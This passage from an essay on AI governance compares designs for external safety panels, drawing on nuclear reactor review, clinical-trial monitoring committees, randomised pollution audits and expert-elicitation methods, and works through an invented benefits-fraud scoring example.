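A panel that knows less than the company may find the power to publish more useful than a veto. If its only choices are to halt a release or do nothing, it may hesitate to stop a product that may have cost a great deal to develop, perhaps on the basis of a test it does not fully understand. A panel that can publish could instead report, for example, that the company tested a model on ten uses but intends to sell it for a hundred, and ask for evidence about the rest. Customers, journalists and regulators can then ask the company for the same evidence.

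Publication also lets outsiders see how well the panel is performing. Douek could criticise the Oversight Board in detail because it publishes its decisions, its reasons and its tally of Meta's responses. The Board's co-chairs can also comment publicly without deciding a case. In October 2026 they issued a statement on Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). A private veto leaves no such record. If OpenAI's committee never halts a release, outsiders will not know whether every model was safe, whether the company fixed problems after a quiet warning, or whether the committee missed problems.

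Choosing directors is the least direct of these powers and potentially the broadest. Directors can replace a chief executive, pay for more safety testing or order managers to give a panel the documents it needs, all before a dangerous model comes to them for review. But a trust that changes the board after an accident has acted too late to prevent it, so the trust needs a way to learn about problems before the public does.

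## Designs that strengthen a panel, and the evidence for each

Most of the weaknesses AI panels have shown existed before AI, and people in nuclear safety, medicine and pollution control have already tried to fix them. The evidence for their solutions ranges from randomised experiments to a single well-documented case.

### A committee the agency must consult

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial reactors, cannot choose whether its advisory panel reviews an application. The U.S. Code's *License applications* section requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor, and the committee's report is public except for classified parts. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC appoints up to 15 ACRS members for four-year terms. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the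 committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners.

Compulsory review mainly helps a panel meet the test of effect, because the agency cannot avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also has more time to judge than most panels. *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) reports about ten full meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings a year. The committee has its own support staff, although their director is a senior employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

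The committee's review of a small reactor designed by NuScale is a good example of what this can achieve. The reactor was meant to cool itself in an emergency without pumps. Its water contains boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. Boron stays behind when water boils, and by early 2020 committee members had noticed that the steam would therefore condense into water with too little of it. If that water reached the core, the reaction could restart.

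ACRS recommended approval in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), after confirming that NuScale's design changes responded to the committee's concerns. It also listed accidents that the changes did not fully cover and asked to review the recovery plans for them later. Where members disagreed, the report gave both views. For example, some members thought NuScale should have finished validating its steam generators before approval.

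This is better evidence of influence than an agreement rate, because outsiders can follow the order of events. An NRC document dates NuScale's internal report on the deficiency to 27 February 2020, after the committee had raised the problem at its meetings. But this is only one case, and the agency's staff might have found the problem without the committee. In Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*, a NuScale spokeswoman also said that the concern came from "an extremely conservative analysis" of highly improbable events.

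In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum (Federal Register, 2025). In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant objections (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

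The committee had already changed how it decides what to review. Its chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners in June that it was "not a gate that you have to go through", according to the transcript, NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026). One member with the relevant expertise now recommends whether to review a document, whereas previously every member read it before the committee decided. The committee had 12 members when Halnon joined five or six years earlier, and ACRS's *737th Meeting* (2026) lists nine.

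The order could shrink the reviews but not abolish them, because only Congress can change the statute. The FDA's drug committees had no such protection when their meetings fell by almost two thirds. A law requiring review of every advanced AI model would similarly guarantee that the review happens, but not that it is thorough.

Compulsory review does not guarantee access either. The vice chairman, Dave Petti, said some applicants label too much of their material proprietary. In one case, members had to view material on a screen and could not discuss it because the meeting was public. Closed sessions would let members discuss such material, but would leave the public less able to judge the advice.

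### Seeing the results while a trial is running

In many clinical trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug. A data monitoring committee of experts therefore reviews the results for each treatment group as they come in, to check whether the drug is killing people. According to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*, its members are often the only people with this access. Clinical Leader (2024), a trade publication, reports that FDA draft guidance would keep even the trial's steering committee from seeing outcomes by group.

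The sponsor of a clinical trial convenes a data monitoring committee, whose main task is to recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial (King & Spalding, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, 2024). This design lets a panel pass the test of access, and it makes the panel's advice more effective because the advice arrives before most of the harm has happened.

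On its monitoring board's advice, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving patients two heart drugs in April 1989. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and a committee tests once for a difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. If it tests five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one is about 14%. Committees therefore usually require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early.

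Access also does not guarantee good advice. NPR reported that in late 1999 the safety board for a large trial of Vioxx saw more heart problems and deaths among patients on the drug than among those on an older painkiller, and let the trial continue. The evidence for monitoring committees consists mostly of individual cases like these two, because running dangerous trials without a committee for comparison would be hard to justify.

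An AI company could adapt the drug-trial design by first releasing a model to a random tenth of its customers. A small committee would receive weekly incident counts for customers on the new and old models, and could advise the company to stop the release. Unlike a drug sponsor, the company could not be prevented from seeing the results, because it would hold the usage records, but the committee would at least learn of problems at the same time. The method works for harms that are common and quickly visible, but it would probably reveal nothing about a disaster that occurs once in several years.

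### Evaluators whom the maker does not pay

A sponsor that designs its own test can make it just informative enough to win approval. A panel could instead commission tests from evaluators whom the sponsor neither chooses nor pays. This would fix problems with independence and access. It would also help members judge, because they could decide what the tests measure.

The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked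 some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this evidence is stronger than the evidence for most panel designs. But it doesn't show which change mattered most. A second inspector can also recheck a pollution reading more easily than the safety of an AI model.

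The main difficulties are funding and confidentiality. All sponsors could pay into a common fund, much as utilities cover the reactor committee's review costs through their annual licence fees. Evaluators would also need enough access to the model to run their own tests, and a sponsor that controls this access can still limit what they find.

### Private estimates and questions with known answers

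Structured elicitation collects each member's judgement before the discussion, earlier than simultaneous voting does. It mainly remedies poor judgement, and it also makes members' errors less dependent on whoever speaks first.

In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), panel members estimate a quantity such as the share of a model's answers that will contain a dangerous error.

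1. Each member studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies in that range.
2. A facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names.
3. Members discuss why they differ, partly to find out whether they understood the question in the same way.
4. Each member privately gives a revised estimate, and the facilitator combines them.

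The statistician Roger Cooke's method also tests the experts. They answer questions to which the organiser knows the answers, giving a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two correct answers should fall outside an expert's ranges. An expert who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, since someone whose ranges were accurate would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 attempts.

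Cooke calculates a calibration score, which measures how well an expert's stated probabilities fit the true answers, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight in the final estimate is

weight = calibration score × information score,

or zero if calibration falls below a chosen threshold. An expert with impressive credentials may therefore count for nothing.

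Experiments support collecting estimates privately in rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed studies of the Delphi technique, an older method in which experts revise their estimates after seeing anonymous feedback. Delphi outperformed ordinary group discussion in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. It outperformed a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the IDEA protocol with 76 people who predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Combined estimates almost always outperformed individual ones, and both kinds improved after discussion and revision.

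The gains from Cooke's weights are less certain. Robert Clemen (2008) tested the weights on data from 14 studies, using questions that had not been used to set them, and found no clear advantage over a simple average. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) later found a clear advantage across 62 studies. A panel could safely adopt private estimates first and add the weights later.

Private first estimates may also reduce deference to machines. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it.

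The method requires a trained facilitator and good test questions. For an AI panel, the questions could be about older models, for example "How many of 1,000 attempts to bypass this model's safeguards succeeded?" A good score is weak evidence of skill at predicting failures that have never happened. Discussion may also fail to bring members' judgments closer together, as it did when AI safety researchers scored research proposals.

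### A duty to answer and to come back

Since 1981, the NRC has had to respond in writing within 90 days when the reactor committee recommends starting work on a new rule. If it rejects or postpones the idea, it must give reasons, and it publishes both the recommendation and its response, according to NRC's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1981). Meta has a similar 60-day duty to its Oversight Board, but federal regulation sets the NRC's duty, so it does not depend on a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Office could adopt the same practice when it closes an alert from its Scientific Panel.

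A duty to answer a panel's advice strengthens the panel's effect, but the quality of the answers varies. In the NuScale case, the NRC's staff replied to the committee within four weeks. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that the staff agreed with the recommendation to approve the design but said only that it "acknowledges" the committee's request to review the unfinished safety work, which committed the agency to nothing. In November the committee followed up with a letter reviewing the staff's response on boron (ACRS, 2020). Such letters let outsiders see what a disagreement is about, but they don't prove that a duty to reply changes decisions.

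The convening body should also have to consult the panel again if important new evidence arrives, if it wants to base its decision on different grounds, or if the sponsor proposes a different use. Under this rule, the FDA would have had to return to its panel before approving aducanumab on the basis of amyloid removal. The rule would also have applied when Axon moved from a police trial of armed drones to drones in schools.

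This design requires repeated meetings, but a second review can be much shorter than the first. Petti told the NRC commissioners that reviews limited to what had changed were "very efficient", and praised an applicant that had marked every change in its safety report. An AI company could mark the changes in its model updates in the same way, provided that someone outside the company decided which ones were large enough to send back to the panel.

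### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green would place the main safeguard before an algorithm is adopted. In the first stage of his proposal, a government agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must justify that use in writing. The agency must consider whether the use is acceptable at all, how much the decision depends on human discretion, and whether tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable. If staff are supposed to catch the algorithm's errors, the agency must also provide evidence that they can.

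Green suggests getting this evidence from laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because they are easy to recruit, and then with the staff who will use the algorithm. In the second stage of Green's proposal, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

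An article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU passed its AI Act, proposed compulsory randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. If a system had biases that its overseers could not prevent, nobody would be allowed to use it in that form. The Act requires human oversight of these systems but not randomised trials of that oversight.

A trial can be small if the expected improvement is large. Suppose staff now catch 30% of an algorithm's wrong recommendations, and an agency hopes a new procedure will raise this to 50%. With about 90 wrong recommendations in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, if the judgements are independent. Detecting a small improvement or comparing groups of claimants would require many more.

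This design improves access, because the panel receives evidence that the agency might otherwise never have collected. It also strengthens effect, because the agency must wait for approval. Many experiments have found that people oversee algorithms poorly, so there is good evidence for the problem the design addresses. The evidence that the design solves it is much weaker, since Green argues from principle and from similar procedures elsewhere. An agency could also still satisfy the rule with a long report that few people read.

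### A benefits-fraud score under two designs

An invented example shows how these designs could work together. A welfare office wants software to score 100,000 benefit claims a year and flag 5,000 for possible fraud. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim and decides whether to suspend payment. About 2% of claims are fraudulent.

The software has a fault that nobody has noticed. When an employer files wage records late, the software records that month's pay as zero and then treats the next month's pay as undeclared income. This mostly affects the 10% of claimants whose earnings are irregular.

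| | Irregular earnings | Other claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged and fraudulent | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged but honest | 1,900 | 2,100 | 4,000 |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 19% | 2% | 4% |

Under the usual design, the panel meets for a day and reads a summary by the vendor. The vendor correctly reports that a flagged claim is ten times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, and that a caseworker checks every flag. An alert member may work out that four in five flagged claims are honest. But the summary gives figures only for all claims combined, so the panel would find the fault only if someone thought to ask about irregular earnings and the vendor had the answer. The panel would probably advise the office to go ahead and watch for bias.

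Under the stronger design, the office cannot use the score until the panel has reported and the city council has approved the score. The panel hires an evaluator, who draws 500 claims at random from people with irregular earnings and 500 from everyone else. Investigators check all 1,000 without seeing the scores. Of the 490 or so honest claims in each group, the evaluator should find that the software flagged about 95 from people with irregular earnings and about 12 from everyone else. A comparison with payroll records then reveals the missing wages, without anyone having to explain how the software combines its inputs.

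The panel also has caseworkers judge old claims whose outcomes are known. If they reject 30% of the wrong flags and 20% of the correct ones, over a year they would suspend payments to 2,800 honest claimants and 800 fraudulent ones, or 3.5 honest people for each fraudulent one. Without the caseworkers' review the ratio would be 4 to 1, so the vendor's main safeguard would achieve very little.

No data exist for some questions, such as how many honest claimants would fall behind on their rent after a suspension. Members estimate the answer privately, discuss their estimates and revise them. The panel uses the result to decide how many wrongful suspensions should end a pilot. Once the vendor has corrected the fault, two or three members monitor the pilot and see weekly results for each group of claimants.

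| Problem | Usual design | Stronger design |
|---|---|---|
| Late wage records look like hidden income | panel misses it unless a member asks | evaluator's random sample exposes it |
| Caseworkers accept most wrong flags | panel reads about the check but never tests it | trial with known answers measures it |
| An update brings the fault back | office learns from complaints | monitors see it if they continue after the pilot |
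| Office later suspends payments automatically | nobody asks the panel | change of use sends the score back to the panel |
| Residents object to scoring claimants at all | nobody asks them | council decides before use |
| Investigators cannot recognise some kinds of fraud | panel misses it | panel misses it |

The last problem remains because every test relies on investigators to judge which claims are fraudulent. The stronger design also needs 1,000 extra investigations and several months. That effort seems reasonable for a system that could wrongly stop thousands of people's income each year, but excessive for one that sorts the office's post.

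A general-purpose AI model would be harder to examine this way, because an evaluator can randomly sample benefit claims but not the model's future uses.

### Slow reviews, scarce experts and borrowed credibility

Strong panels can be slow, and critics have made this complaint about the reactor committee for years. Emche and colleagues interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members, and most wanted narrower and shorter reviews. The resulting report recommended that Congress stop requiring the committee to review every application. Its publisher, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants new reactors built quickly, but the committee had proposed some similar reforms in 2019. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) also recommends that the committee leave routine matters alone.

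Part of the delay arose because the committee used to begin most of its work late in the NRC's review. NuScale applied in December 2016, and the boron problem emerged about three years later, when design changes were presumably more expensive. The committee now works in parallel with the agency's staff, and members told the commissioners that they had just finished one application in one or two meetings. An AI panel could likewise start while a company is still planning its safety tests.

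Limiting reviews to novel issues also saves time, but somebody must first recognise what is novel. The danger at NuScale arose from how boron, which reactors had used in their water for decades, behaved in a new cooling system. If one member decides that a part is familiar, the rest may never examine how it interacts with new parts.

A shortage of experts without ties is harder to solve. Emche and colleagues suggested a reactor committee of about ten people from varied backgrounds, including former industry employees, and looser experience requirements in new fields such as AI. An AI panel could follow this advice and use questions with known answers to check whether less experienced members judge well. Specialists with ties could argue opposing sides in front of the members, as in the debate experiments, without voting. Employing a few full-time technical staff, and paying them enough to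 give up outside work, may also be easier than finding dozens of part-time members with no ties.

The last objection is that a better panel can make a bad system look respectable. Green argues that even perfect human oversight would not fix an algorithm that is unjust when it works as intended, and would make it harder to oppose. An error-free fraud score could still subject poor people to surveillance that richer people never face.

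Something similar happened on a smaller scale with NuScale. When Greentech Media asked the company about the unresolved safety questions, its spokeswoman quoted the committee's conclusion that the reactor could operate "without undue risk". The committee's report had also listed those questions as unfinished work. A panel can make such selective quotation harder by putting its conditions in the same sentence as its approval and by naming the uses it did not examine. A panel cannot settle whether a system should exist at all, so Green leaves that decision to the public.
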